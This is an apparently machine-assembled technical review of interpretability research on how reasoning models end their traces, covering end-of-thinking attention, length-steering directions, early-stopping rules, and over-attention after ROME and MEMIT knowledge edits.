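Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer depends on the trace. They built pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. They then copied the vector at the number stated near the end of one trace into the run on the other question. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the output shifts completely to the other run's answer), patching this one token had an effect of up to about 0.5. In later layers this effect faded, and patching the last tokens before the final answer began to matter. Information therefore passes from the trace to the answer in the middle layers, roughly where the reasoning-focus heads are.

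This experiment shows that the content of the trace affects the answer. It doesn't rule out that some of the information passes through the end-of-thinking token, because Zhang and colleagues patched only the trace's concluding phrase and the end of the answer. It also doesn't show what ends a trace, since they used only completed traces.

### What the end-of-thinking token attends to

*Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the end-of-thinking token in a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters attends to passages that open a line of reasoning or state a key conclusion, and attends little to repetitions and abandoned attempts.

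They turned this observation into a method for removing redundant text while the model is still reasoning. Every 200 tokens, the software adds a short instruction to stop and summarise, followed by an end-of-thinking token. It records how much attention this token gives to each earlier token and averages the weights within each reasoning step. It then deletes the keys and values of the least attended tokens, starting with the least attended steps. Finally, it removes the instruction and lets the model continue reasoning.

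Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 63.4% in the Qwen model and from 52.6% to 55.9in an 8B Llama model. Two of the benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. On these two, Choi and colleagues also compared their method with deleting tokens at random. The Qwen model solved 11 problems on AIME 2024 without deletion, 11 with random deletion and 14 with the attention-based method. On AIME 2025, it solved 7, 10 and 11. Random deletion therefore produced most of the gain on AIME 2025, and with so few problems, it remains uncertain whether choosing tokens by attention weight works better than choosing them at random.

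Choi and colleagues did not test whether concentrating attention on the main conclusions makes a model stop sooner, but their figures for the size of the key-value cache hint that it does not always do so. In 4 of 12 comparisons, the average cache was larger with deletion than without. On AIME 2025, for example, the Llama model's cache averaged 7,375 tokens with deletion and 7,088 without. The cache is unlikely to be larger despite deletions unless the model writes more text, so the model probably reasoned for longer in these cases.

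### Attention fixed on an answer option

The most suggestive attention maps are in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They show a wrong line of reasoning with attention fixed on the letter of a multiple-choice option. In parallel reasoning, a model writes many traces for the same question, and the software takes a vote among their answers. Bi and colleagues trained a module called STOP to identify unpromising traces early, so that the model doesn't have to complete them.

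The software pauses each trace after a fixed number of tokens and appends a few special tokens. A small module of additional weights processes these tokens, and a classifier turns the result into a score. To train the module, Bi and colleagues had the model continue each partial trace 32 times and used the share of correct answers as the target score. In their main test, a 1.5B model started 64 traces per question, and the software kept the 8 with the highest scores after 2,048 tokens. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 37.9% for the selected traces, compared with 30.1% without selection, and the number of generated tokens fell by about 74%.

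In a high-scoring example, the module's tokens attended to turning points in the reasoning, such as the word "don't". In a low-scoring example, attention shifted early to the answer option "B" and mostly skipped words that mark logical steps, which Bi and colleagues describe as premature closure.

However, these attention maps come from the module that judges the trace, not the model that writes it. The additional weights are active only for the module's own tokens, and the model that writes the trace stays frozen. In a test without these weights, the selected traces scored 31.7% on AIME 2024, against 36.7% with them, so training changed how the module reads a trace. The maps may mean that traces which settle on an option without checking it tend to be wrong. They don't show that the model attended to "B" while writing, or that such attention made it settle on that option.

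### When an inserted end-of-thinking token fails

Koh and colleagues directly changed attention to the end-of-thinking token and measured whether the reasoning ended. They tested distilled R1 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and GPQA.

Two existing methods determined when to interrupt a trace. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever the model writes "Wait" and exits if its confidence in that answer exceeds 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for a trial answer every 256 tokens and exits once three in a row agree. The software inserts an end-of-thinking token at the exit point or when the trace has used up its token budget.

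Inserting an end-of-thinking token often failed to end the reasoning. Koh and colleagues counted a failure whenever the model generated another such token in its answer. This never happened when the model had ended its trace itself. After insertions, failures were more frequent when the early exit removed more of the reasoning. For the 14B R1 model with DEER on MATH-500, the failure rate was low when the exit removed less than 20% of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than 90%.

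The text before the second end-of-thinking token looks like a continuation of the interrupted trace. In the 14B R1 model with DEER, the length of this text correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens that the exit had saved. On AIME, "Wait" appeared a median of 22 times in this text and never after the second token.

Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens attend too little to the inserted one. To test this, they added a constant α to the attention score that the inserted token receives, before the softmax:

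new score = old score + α

They did this in every layer and head, for every position after the inserted token. The change multiplies the token's exponential by exp(α), which is 7.4 for α = 2 and 54.6 for α = 4. A token with an attention weight of 0.01 would then have a weight of 0.07 or 0.36. They generated the answer with and without this bias from the same trace, so the earlier reasoning was identical. They used α = 4 for the 14B R1 model and α = 2 for the others. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

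| Model | Exit method | Failures (%) | Answer length in tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 1.5B | DEER | 2.2 → 0.1 | 1,059 → 557 | 42.5 → 48.0 |
| R1, 1.5B | DynaSoR | 2.5 → 0.0 | 1,127 → 386 | 43.2 → 49.1 |
| R1, 14B | DEER | 16.3 → 3.8 | 1,252 → 667 | 73.3 → 75.1 |
| R1, 14B | DynaSoR | 28.4 → 13.0 | 1,761 → 1,065 | 74.0 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | DEER | 1.4 → 0.2 | 917 → 832 | 82.9 → 82.6 |
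| Qwen3-14B | DynaSoR | 2.9 → 1.5 | 1,786 → 1,297 | 73.3 → 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | DEER | 33.9 → 28.0 | 2,282 → 2,213 | 83.2 → 81.1 |
| QwQ-32B | DynaSoR | 22.8 → 14.8 | 2,055 → 1,615 | 84.2 → 80.3 |

The failure rate fell in every case, most clearly in the 14B R1 model, but many failures remained in QwQ-32B. When the researchers gave QwQ-32B an empty trace, it generated a second end-of-thinking token in 60% of cases. They attribute its failures mainly to a habit learned in training.

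The effect depends on which token receives the extra attention. Koh and colleagues applied the same bias to other tokens in the 14B R1 model. Biasing the token directly before the inserted one made failures more frequent and answers longer. Biasing the marker that opens the trace, or the token ten positions before the inserted one, did not clearly reduce failure frequency or answer length. The benefit therefore doesn't come simply from taking attention away from the trace.

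Changing the text also reduced failures. With the same model and DEER, adding a second end-of-thinking token directly after the first reduced them from 16.3% to 4.4%. Adding a sentence before the token to announce that the final answer would follow reduced them to 0.1%. By contrast, when the researchers prevented the model from writing another end-of-thinking token, the average answer grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%. The model evidently kept reasoning, although it could no longer mark the end of its resumed reasoning.

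Koh and colleagues infer from these results that insufficient attention is one cause of the failures. The evidence that attention was insufficient is weaker than the evidence that extra attention helps. At α = −4, which reduces attention to the inserted token, answers grew to 1,658 tokens on average, but the failure rate fell slightly, to 13.3%. Strongly negative values raised both answer length and the failure rate only in a wider range of tests. Extra attention could also help where the original attention was normal, just as adding the announcing sentence helps even though leaving it out is not a defect.

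### When extra attention ends the reasoning too early

The bias raised average accuracy in the 14B R1 model with DEER but lowered it in cases where the model had resumed its reasoning. On MATH-500, the model answered 91 of 99 such cases correctly without the bias and 79 with it. On GSM8K, the number of correct answers fell from 37 to 30 out of 44. Where the model had not resumed its reasoning, accuracy rose by two to three percentage points on both benchmarks.

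Koh and colleagues attribute the losses to exits that came too soon. The resumed reasoning partly made up for the missing steps, and the bias suppressed it. Here a change in attention ended reasoning prematurely, which is the strongest support for the view. However, the circumstances were unusual, because the software had already interrupted the trace and the extra attention went to a token that the model had learned to treat as the start of its answer.

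Koh and colleagues' main result is that too little attention to a boundary token can prolong reasoning. This doesn't imply that too much attention to an edited entity, which is a different change, ends reasoning. In interrupted traces, over-attention to the entity might even have the opposite effect, because a higher score for the entity would reduce the softmax weight on the inserted end-of-thinking token. On Koh and colleagues' account, the model would then be more likely to continue reasoning.

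They came closest to testing an ordinary word when they applied the bias to the token ten positions earlier, which didn't clearly help to end the reasoning. But they chose that token for its position, not its meaning, and applied the bias only after the trace had closed. Testing whether an over-attended entity shortens a trace would require raising attention to it while the model is still reasoning and recording when the model generates the end-of-thinking token on its own.

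## The view that a direction in the hidden states sets the length of reasoning

The final residual stream vector determines the next token, so attention to any token, including the end-of-thinking token, can affect when a trace ends only through what it adds to the stream. Some researchers look for the cause of stopping in the stream itself. They think a single direction, much the same for every problem, largely controls how long a model reasons. If they are right, shifting the vector along this direction should lengthen or shorten a trace, regardless of which tokens the attention heads attend to.

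### Very short traces and their errors

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, noticed that distilled R1 models sometimes fail on simple problems after writing very little. Responses with reasoning traces of under 2,000 tokens were often less accurate than average, even though one would expect short traces to come from easy problems. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, Sun and colleagues reported a drop in accuracy of about 20%.

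Most errors among the short responses come from the very shortest. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the shortest 5% of responses to the hardest MATH problems were 78.6% correct, and the shortest 20% were 93.4% correct. The responses between the 5th and 20th percentiles of length must therefore have been about 98% correct.

On GSM8K, however, the shortest 5% of responses were more accurate than average in all three main models. Across these models and five benchmarks, they scored below average in only 6 of 15 cases. Very brief reasoning is therefore a warning sign only on some problems, and the correlation can't show that brevity caused the errors.

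### Steering along a length direction

To find out what distinguishes short from long reasoning inside a model, Sun and colleagues collected its responses to 2,000 GSM8K training problems. Traces of under 100 tokens formed the short group and traces of over 1,000 tokens the long group. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream vectors over the tokens of each trace, averaged the results over each group, and subtracted:

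length direction = average for long traces − average for short traces

They then added α times this direction to the stream at every layer while the model was reasoning, with α between −0.08 and 0.08. They tested this on 200 problems from GSM8K and 140 from the hardest level of MATH. In distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, traces grew longer as α increased. When they steered one layer at a time, the middle layers had the largest effect.

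Steering towards longer traces raised the 8B Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K by about 10% but lowered the 1.5B Qwen model's by about as much. On the hard MATH problems, longer reasoning brought no reliable gain. Steering towards shorter traces generally reduced accuracy. Because the question and the weights stayed the same in these runs, the change to the hidden states must have caused both the shorter traces and the additional errors.

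What the direction represents is less clear. The short and long groups contain different problems, so the difference between them may partly reflect difficulty. The difference also seems to reflect style. On a problem that asks what percentage of a dance class takes hip-hop, the 8B Llama model without steering worked through the arithmetic in its trace. When steered towards short reasoning, it only listed the calculations in its trace and carried them out correctly in its answer. The reasoning had moved to the answer, so the shorter trace was not a case of premature termination.

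### Editing what the heads write

Sun and colleagues looked for the attention heads that push the stream towards short reasoning. For each head, they averaged the vector it adds to the stream over the short traces and measured how strongly the average pointed against the length direction. Only a few heads, mostly in the middle layers, had high values. They selected the top 4% of heads.

ThinkEdit changes the output matrix W of each selected head. If u is the length direction at that layer, scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix, the edit is:

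new W = W (I − u uᵀ)

The edit changes the head's output from a vector o to o − (o · u) u, which has no component along u. In two dimensions, with u = (0, 1), an output of (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). The formula removes components that favour long reasoning as well as those that favour short reasoning, but in the selected heads they mostly favour short reasoning. The edit changes about 0.2% of the model's parameters.

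ThinkEdit changes what attention heads output but leaves their query and key matrices unchanged, so a head that receives the same input still gives each token the same attention weight. Heads in later layers may attend differently, because the edits change the residual stream that reaches them.

Attention weights could still affect the length of reasoning. Extra attention to an entity would push the residual stream towards short reasoning if the vector that an attention head copies from the entity points in that direction. Sun and colleagues did not examine which tokens the selected heads attend to.

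The table shows results before and after the edit, averaged over ten runs. Accuracy is in percent and trace length in tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, all responses | Accuracy, shortest 5% | Length, all responses | Length, shortest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.2 → 84.6 | 88.5 → 92.6 | 768 → 1,127 | 79 → 103 |
| Qwen 1.5B, hardest MATH | 75.5 → 75.1 | 91.5 → 95.2 | 6,360 → 5,522 | 805 → 853 |
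| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 82.3 → 89.4 | 88.9 → 96.3 | 597 → 928 | 73 → 110 |
| Llama 8B, hardest MATH | 85.5 → 86.5 | 78.6 → 95.8 | 4,789 → 4,774 | 618 → 806 |
| Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 90.8 → 93.8 | 96.3 → 96.3 | 355 → 538 | 77 → 102 |
| Qwen 14B, hardest MATH | 90.3 → 91.0 | 89.4 → 96.7 | 4,306 → 4,244 | 629 → 746 |

Sun and colleagues report average gains of 3.34% overall and 6.39% on short responses. About half of the total gain across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark comes from the 1.5B model on elementary mathematics questions from MMLU. Its accuracy there rose from 68.5% to 90.7%, partly because the unedited model had sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format. The gain on short responses is also harder to interpret, because the shortest 5% of responses after the edit may be to different problems than the shortest 5% before it.

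Overall trace length reportedly fell by only 0.27%, but this average mostly reflects benchmarks with long traces. On GSM8K, traces became about 50% longer in all three models.

Extra length alone does not explain the better answers. For comparison, the researchers appended "Wait" to every trace shorter than 500 tokens. In the 8B Llama model, this lengthened the shortest 5% of GSM8K traces to 132 tokens on average, more than the 110 that ThinkEdit produced, but overall GSM8K accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 89.4% with ThinkEdit. In a 32B Qwen model, ThinkEdit raised GSM8K accuracy from 93.0% to 95.3% but made little difference on the MATH benchmarks.

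The comparisons do not include an edit to the same number of randomly chosen heads, so it is uncertain how much the choice of heads matters. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for finding heads that carry a direction associated with correct answers, suggests that the choice could matter. Many heads encode such a direction, but intervening on them changes the answer for only a small subset.

### Directions tied to the moment of stopping

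The length direction comes from averages over whole traces. In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) instead compared early and late positions within the same trace, using the 7B distilled Qwen model. They split each trace at the point where the probability of the correct answer's first token reached 0.9 and stayed there. The halt vector is the average difference between the vectors after and before this point.

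Adding the halt vector at layer 18 of 28 shortened the model's traces. Over 64 problems, the correlation between steering strength and trace length was −0.82. When the added vector was 10% as long as the average stream vector, traces became 31% shorter and accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. In a separate test at layer 6, adding an equally long vector in a direction built from a guessing game had almost no effect on trace length.

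A change in the stream can therefore make a model close its trace too soon. Steering can also disturb the reasoning itself, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. At layer 6, steering at the same strength left accuracy at only 14%. Jayabahu and Adeleke also note that the effect on stopping is unsurprising. The halt vector separates late positions from early ones, so it pushes the model towards what it normally does near the end of a trace.

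Their attempts to train this behaviour into the weights show that a model's position along one direction does not determine the length of its reasoning. They first trained the layers up to layer 18 to increase the stream's component along the halt vector. The version with the largest increase wrote 43% more and no longer produced the end-of-thinking token. They then trained these layers to reproduce the whole steered vector, keeping the components in all other directions at their natural values. After training on only 24 problems, the model reasoned about a quarter less on five new benchmarks, with nearly unchanged accuracy. The later layers evidently respond to the whole vector rather than only to its component along the halt vector.

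Damage to the weights can also make reasoning too long. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*To Reason but Not to Stop*, 2026) studied pruning, which sets a share of a model's weights to zero to save computation. They replayed traces from unpruned models through pruned ones and measured the probability that the pruned model assigned to the end-of-thinking token at the point where the unpruned model had stopped. For the 7B distilled Qwen model on MATH-500, this probability was 0.996 with 50% of the weights removed, 0.924 with 60% removed and 0.040 with 70% removed.

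At 60% pruning, the model could still recognise a good stopping point in a trace it had not generated, but it often failed to reach one in its own. Among problems that the unpruned model solved, the share of traces that never ended rose from 3.8% to 16.8% as pruning increased from 50% to 60%, while the share of completed but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. At 60%, about 41% of the endless traces on MATH-500 already contained the correct answer. The models tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of tokens.

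Nguyen and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same point in a trace. They took the average vector of the continuations that ended and subtracted the average of those that never did. Both groups share the problem and all the preceding text, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. The resulting directions were similar across versions of the 7B model with 50% to 70% of weights removed (cosine similarities of at least 0.87). Adding such a direction during reasoning made pruned models end their traces more often and raised their accuracy.

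Pruning changes far more weights than an edit to one fact, so the two may have different effects. Still, these results give no reason to expect that disturbing a model's weights will shorten its reasoning by default. To shorten reasoning, an edit would have to move the residual stream towards states in which the model stops.

Researchers know less about which components raise the end-of-thinking token's probability. *NEAT* (2026) estimates how much individual neurons contribute to predicting this token when the model closes its trace. It selects neurons active mainly near the end and monitors them to decide when to intervene. Estimating their contribution is weaker evidence than switching the neurons off and checking whether the trace continues. ThinkEdit intervenes on particular heads, but its results concern trace length and accuracy, not the token's probability, so they don't fully link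 a particular head to the decision to stop.

### How to tell a short trace from a premature one

Interrupting a trace and forcing an answer shows whether the remaining reasoning would change the answer. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, appended an end-of-thinking token after every sentence in traces from the 32B distilled Qwen model and had the model answer each time. They found the earliest sentence after which the answer no longer changed. If that is the seventh of ten sentences, the answer convergence ratio is 0.7.

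A trace may end prematurely if it stops before its answer has settled, and reasoning after that point may be unnecessary. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures this excess with an overthinking ratio, the share of a trace's tokens that come after a chosen reference point. The ratios peaked near 0 on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning, around 0.8 on GSM8K and MATH-500, and near 0.9 on GPQA and AIME 2024.

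A settled answer may be wrong, since Liu and Wang's ratio compares each forced answer with the model's final answer. The test can also place the settling point too early. Koh and colleagues found that a model may continue reasoning after someone inserts an end-of-thinking token. If it completes the missing steps in its answer, those steps will wrongly appear unnecessary.

Jayabahu and Adeleke compared forced answers with the correct one. They also tracked the model's confidence, which levelled off after a median of about 1,650 tokens in traces with a median length of about 3,700. Stopping each trace at the best moment, which can be identified only in hindsight, would have raised accuracy on their development problems from 66.4% to 82.3%. Continuing to reason made a correct answer wrong on 21.0% of the problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1%.

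### Stopping rules without hindsight

Liu and Wang tested three rules that use only what is available while the model is reasoning. One rule ends the trace when several forced answers in a row agree. Another raises the score of the end-of-thinking token throughout the trace:

new score = old score + α × (highest score − average score)

The highest and average scores both cover the whole vocabulary, so the increase is larger when one token stands out. The remaining rule, Learn-to-Stop, uses a small recurrent network that Liu and Wang trained to detect from the model's final-layer vectors when the answer had settled. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 32B distilled Qwen model, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

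| Benchmark | Full trace | Agreeing answers | Raised token score | Learn-to-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0 (522.7) | 38.4 (331.1) | 38.2 (426.8) | 38.0 (273.2) |
| GSM8K | 89.4 (236.3) | 87.6 (193.1) | 87.6 (221.2) | 86.8 (157.7) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 (1,958.8) | 55.0 (496.4) | 68.0 (954.0) | 90.0 (1,621.1) |
| GPQA | 33.3 (3,278.5) | 14.1 (771.8) | 24.2 (1,544.5) | 30.3 (2,684.9) |
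| AIME 2024 | 73.3 (8,471.5) | 13.3 (1,522.2) | 43.3 (2,431.3) | not reported |

Only some of these results fit Liu and Wang's summary that the accuracy losses are small or absent. On MATH-500, the rule based on agreeing answers cut tokens by three quarters and accuracy by 36 percentage points. A model can evidently give the same provisional answer several times before it has done the necessary work. Raising the end-of-thinking token's score lowered accuracy by 23 points, which shows directly that a higher score for this token can cause premature termination. Learn-to-Stop lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by only one point, but it also saved only 17% of the tokens.

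A more recent learned rule, from *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026), is instead trained to detect when a trace first derives the model's eventual answer. A separate reasoning model located this point in the training traces. The rule's classifier is a single transformer layer with a prediction head, and it reads the final-layer vector at every token. The software closes the trace once most of the last ten predictions are positive.

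Nagle and colleagues tested the rule on four models from the Qwen3 and Ministral families, with 8 or 14 billion parameters. The rule shortened traces by an average of 14% to 55% on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA and the programming benchmark HumanEval. For Qwen3-8B, the average time per MATH-500 problem fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds.

When Nagle and colleagues cut traces at different points, accuracy stopped rising once the final answer had first appeared. This is compatible with Jayabahu and Adeleke's finding that further reasoning often overturns correct answers. If a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, Nagle and colleagues count from where the wrong answer first appears, so their measure excludes the harm that Jayabahu and Adeleke observed.

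The classifier's predictions differed from the true position by a median of 7 tokens. The hidden states thus contain information about whether the answer has appeared, yet without the classifier the model often continues well past that point. A signal that researchers can read from the hidden states does not necessarily make the model stop, so steering experiments are better evidence for this view than accurate stopping rules.

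## The view that over-attention is a side effect of editing a fact

A knowledge edit changes a few of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer about one entity. On one view, the edit has the side effect of changing the entity's vector so that later layers attend to it too much, even when the question has nothing to do with the edited fact. The model then gives the new answer to the wrong questions.

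The experiments behind this view mostly use models that don't write reasoning traces, and measure which answer the model favours after a short prompt. They can show that an edit causes over-attention and that over-attention causes wrong answers, but not that over-attention makes a model stop reasoning early.

### How ROME writes a new fact

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, by Meng and colleagues) changes only W, the second matrix of the MLP in one layer. It targets the last token of the subject, "Tower", because causal tracing had shown that MLP layers strongly affect recall at that token.

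To find the key that represents the Eiffel Tower, the software has the model read about 50 short random texts that end with its name. It records the key that the MLP computes at "Tower" in each text, then averages these keys to get k*.

**Finding the value.** The software next looks for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "New York". It leaves the weights alone for now, replaces the MLP's output at "Tower" with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent to minimise

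loss(z) = −log P(New York) + ω × (change in predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a")

P(New York) is the probability the model gives to "New York" after "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and the software averages the first term over the random texts. The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It penalizes vectors that change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the tower is, and ω sets the weight of this penalty.

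**Writing the pair into the weights.** ROME then changes W so that it maps k* to v*:

new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Wk* is the value that W currently returns for the Eiffel Tower, so v* − Wk* is the change needed. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already stored in the layer. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The denominator is a single number, so Λ is a column vector in the direction of the needed change. Multiplying this column by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

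This matrix has the smallest squared error on the stored pairs of any matrix that maps k* exactly to v*. Meng and colleagues derive it by first assuming that W already minimises the error, so that WC = VKᵀ, where V holds the stored values. Adding the new pair as a constraint, with Λ as its Lagrange multiplier, changes the condition to (new W)C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (new W − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right gives the update. The requirement that the new matrix maps k* to v* then determines Λ.

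The formula also shows what happens to other entities. For any key k, the output changes by

s × (v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

In a two-dimensional example, let C and W both be the identity matrix, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (1, 2). The needed change is (0, 2). Another entity with the key (0.8, 0.6) has s = 0.8, so it receives 0.8 of that change, and its output moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 2.2). An entity with the key (0, 1) has s = 0, so its output stays the same.

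A realistic C can reduce the spillover. If the two coordinates tend to rise together in ordinary text, so that C has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, the entity with the key (0.8, 0.6) receives only half of the change.

This protects entities whose keys differ from k*, but it does not help when a text about something else also mentions the Eiffel Tower. The key at "Tower" is then close to k*, so almost the full change enters the residual stream, where every later position can attend to it.

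MEMIT inserts many facts at once and balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, instead of requiring the new facts to be stored exactly. It also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

### Wrong answers when a text mentions the edited entity

Meng and colleagues checked for side effects with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. After each edit, they tested the model on neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The neighbour score is the percentage of these prompts on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one. In GPT-J, ROME lowered this score only from 83.0 to 78.9, whereas ordinary fine-tuning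 lowered it to 10.3.

These prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited statement in front of each one. The neighbour score in GPT-J then fell from 79 to 33 after ROME edits and from 82 to 40 after MEMIT edits. It also fell in the unedited model, from 83 to 63, perhaps because models tend to repeat text from the prompt. The edits are therefore responsible only for the gap between the edited and unedited models, which is still 30 points for ROME.

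Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such intrusive edits "loud facts". For example, they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome. When a text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

The most detailed study of the cause is by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They edited 1,683 facts, one at a time, and used two tests in which the edited subject appears in the prompt:

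- **The relation test** asks about another property of the edited subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The model passes if the correct colour is more probable than "New York".
- **The distracting-neighbour test** puts the edited statement before a question about a neighbour: "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". The model passes if "Paris" is more probable than "New York".

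Some edits should change a model's other answers. If a model is edited to say that Carl Bosch was a Canadian citizen, its answer about his birthplace might reasonably change, but not its answer about his gender. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 remove test questions that were related to the edit. They call the damage to answers on the remaining questions "specificity failure".

The table gives the percentage of passes in GPT-J. PMET is a variant of MEMIT that also optimises a vector for the attention output but writes only the MLP part into the weights.

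| Model | New fact | Paraphrase of new fact | Neighbour | Relation | Distracting neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.86 | 17.70 | 82.43 | 79.73 | 61.99 |
| ROME | 99.88 | 99.58 | 80.26 | 11.94 | 30.42 |
| MEMIT | 99.64 | 95.47 | 81.42 | 25.78 | 38.00 |
| PMET | 99.40 | 92.67 | 81.49 | 27.68 | 39.79 |

The MEMIT row comes from the paper's main results. An earlier table lists different MEMIT scores for GPT-J, but these are identical to the ones for Llama3 and are probably a copying error.

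The ordinary neighbour score hardly changes, but the relation score falls sharply. After ROME edits, the inserted answer beats the correct one on about 88% of relation prompts. On these prompts, the inserted answer has an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the correct answer.

The damage doesn't extend to everything the model does after reading the edited statement. Wang and colleagues put that statement before questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-J answered 74.1% correctly without an edit and 74.4% after ROME edits. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. An edited entity can therefore distract a model without noticeably harming its answers to unrelated questions, at least when it only has to choose between given options.

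Longer answers may reveal side effects of editing that a yes-or-no test misses. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a ROME-edited model that often ignored the prompt and wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR, topics that match its edits, yet a test based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change in the same model. Such drift could matter in a reasoning trace, which is also free text, but the comparison did not cover attention or the length of reasoning.

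### Tracing the wrong answers to attention

ROME leaves the attention matrices unchanged, but heads in later layers compute their key and value vectors for "Tower" from the edited vector. An edit can therefore change the content a later head copies from "Tower" or the attention weight it gives "Tower".

Wang and colleagues first looked for the parts of GPT-J responsible for the error. They ran the edited model on the distracting-neighbour prompts and stored the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. They then ran the unedited model on the same prompts, replacing some of its outputs with the stored ones at one token position and in six neighbouring layers at a time.

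The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points in this experiment. Replacing MLP outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points, and replacing attention outputs in the middle and upper layers at the last token lowered it by up to 3.74 points. These two effects add up to more than the full edit's effect because they lie on the same path. The MLP changes the vector at "Tower", and attention carries that change to the last token. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) likewise finds that attention in the middle and later layers accounts for most of the shift towards the new answer after a successful edit.

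This locates the error but does not explain it, because replacing an attention output changes both the attention weights and the content. Even a head that gave "Tower" its usual weight would pass on an error if the content had changed.

To examine the weights separately, Wang and colleagues measured how much the last token's attention weights differed between the edited and unedited models, summing the KL divergence over heads and over the layers where attention had mattered most. They call this change attention drift. The inserted answer tended to be more probable when the drift was larger, with a correlation of 0.49 on the distracting-neighbour test and 0.62 on the relation test.

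They then compared narrower measures:

| Change in attention weights | Distracting neighbour | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| To the subject's last token, most affected head in each layer | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| To all other tokens, most affected head in each layer | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| To the subject's last token, all heads together | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Attention to the edited subject predicts the error best, especially when it is concentrated in single heads, but the differences are modest. Changes in attention to other tokens predict the error almost as well, as expected, since those tokens lose whatever weight "Tower" gains.

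A large edit might also raise both attention to the subject and the probability of the inserted answer, without one causing the other. Wang and colleagues partly checked this by correlating the error with the size of the edit, measured as the distance between the hidden states before and after it. The correlation was 0.01 on the distracting-neighbour test and 0.31 on the relation test. Edit size therefore cannot easily explain the first result, but it may explain part of the second.

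### Restoring the original attention weights

Intervening on the attention weights gives stronger evidence than correlations. Wang and colleagues recorded the unedited model's attention weights on the test prompts and substituted them into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The rest of the edit stayed in place, including the new content at "Tower".

When the middle and upper layers had their original weights, the probability of the inserted answer fell by 54.0% on the distracting-neighbour test and by 89.6% on the relation test. The probability of the correct answer rose by 28.6% and 739.2%, respectively. These are relative changes, and the 739.2% increase starts from a very low value, but it is still hard to reconcile with the averages reported elsewhere in the paper. A 739% increase from 3.3% would give about 28%, but the unedited model assigns the correct answer only 8.8%. The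 figure may come from a different sample or a different way of averaging, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Wang and colleagues also restored only one number per head, the pre-softmax attention score from the last token to the edited subject's last token. This improved the answers almost as much as restoring all the weights. Most of the effect of attention drift therefore comes from extra attention to the edited subject rather than from a general disturbance of the heads.

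Suppose that a head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.1 before the edit and 0.3 after it, and that the edited content would add 10 to the score of "New York" at a weight of 1. The head then adds 3 to that score in the edited model, but only 1 if the original weight is restored. Over-attention accounts for two thirds of the error in this invented example, but only by amplifying content that the edit introduced. If the content had stayed the same, the extra attention would not have raised the score of "New York".

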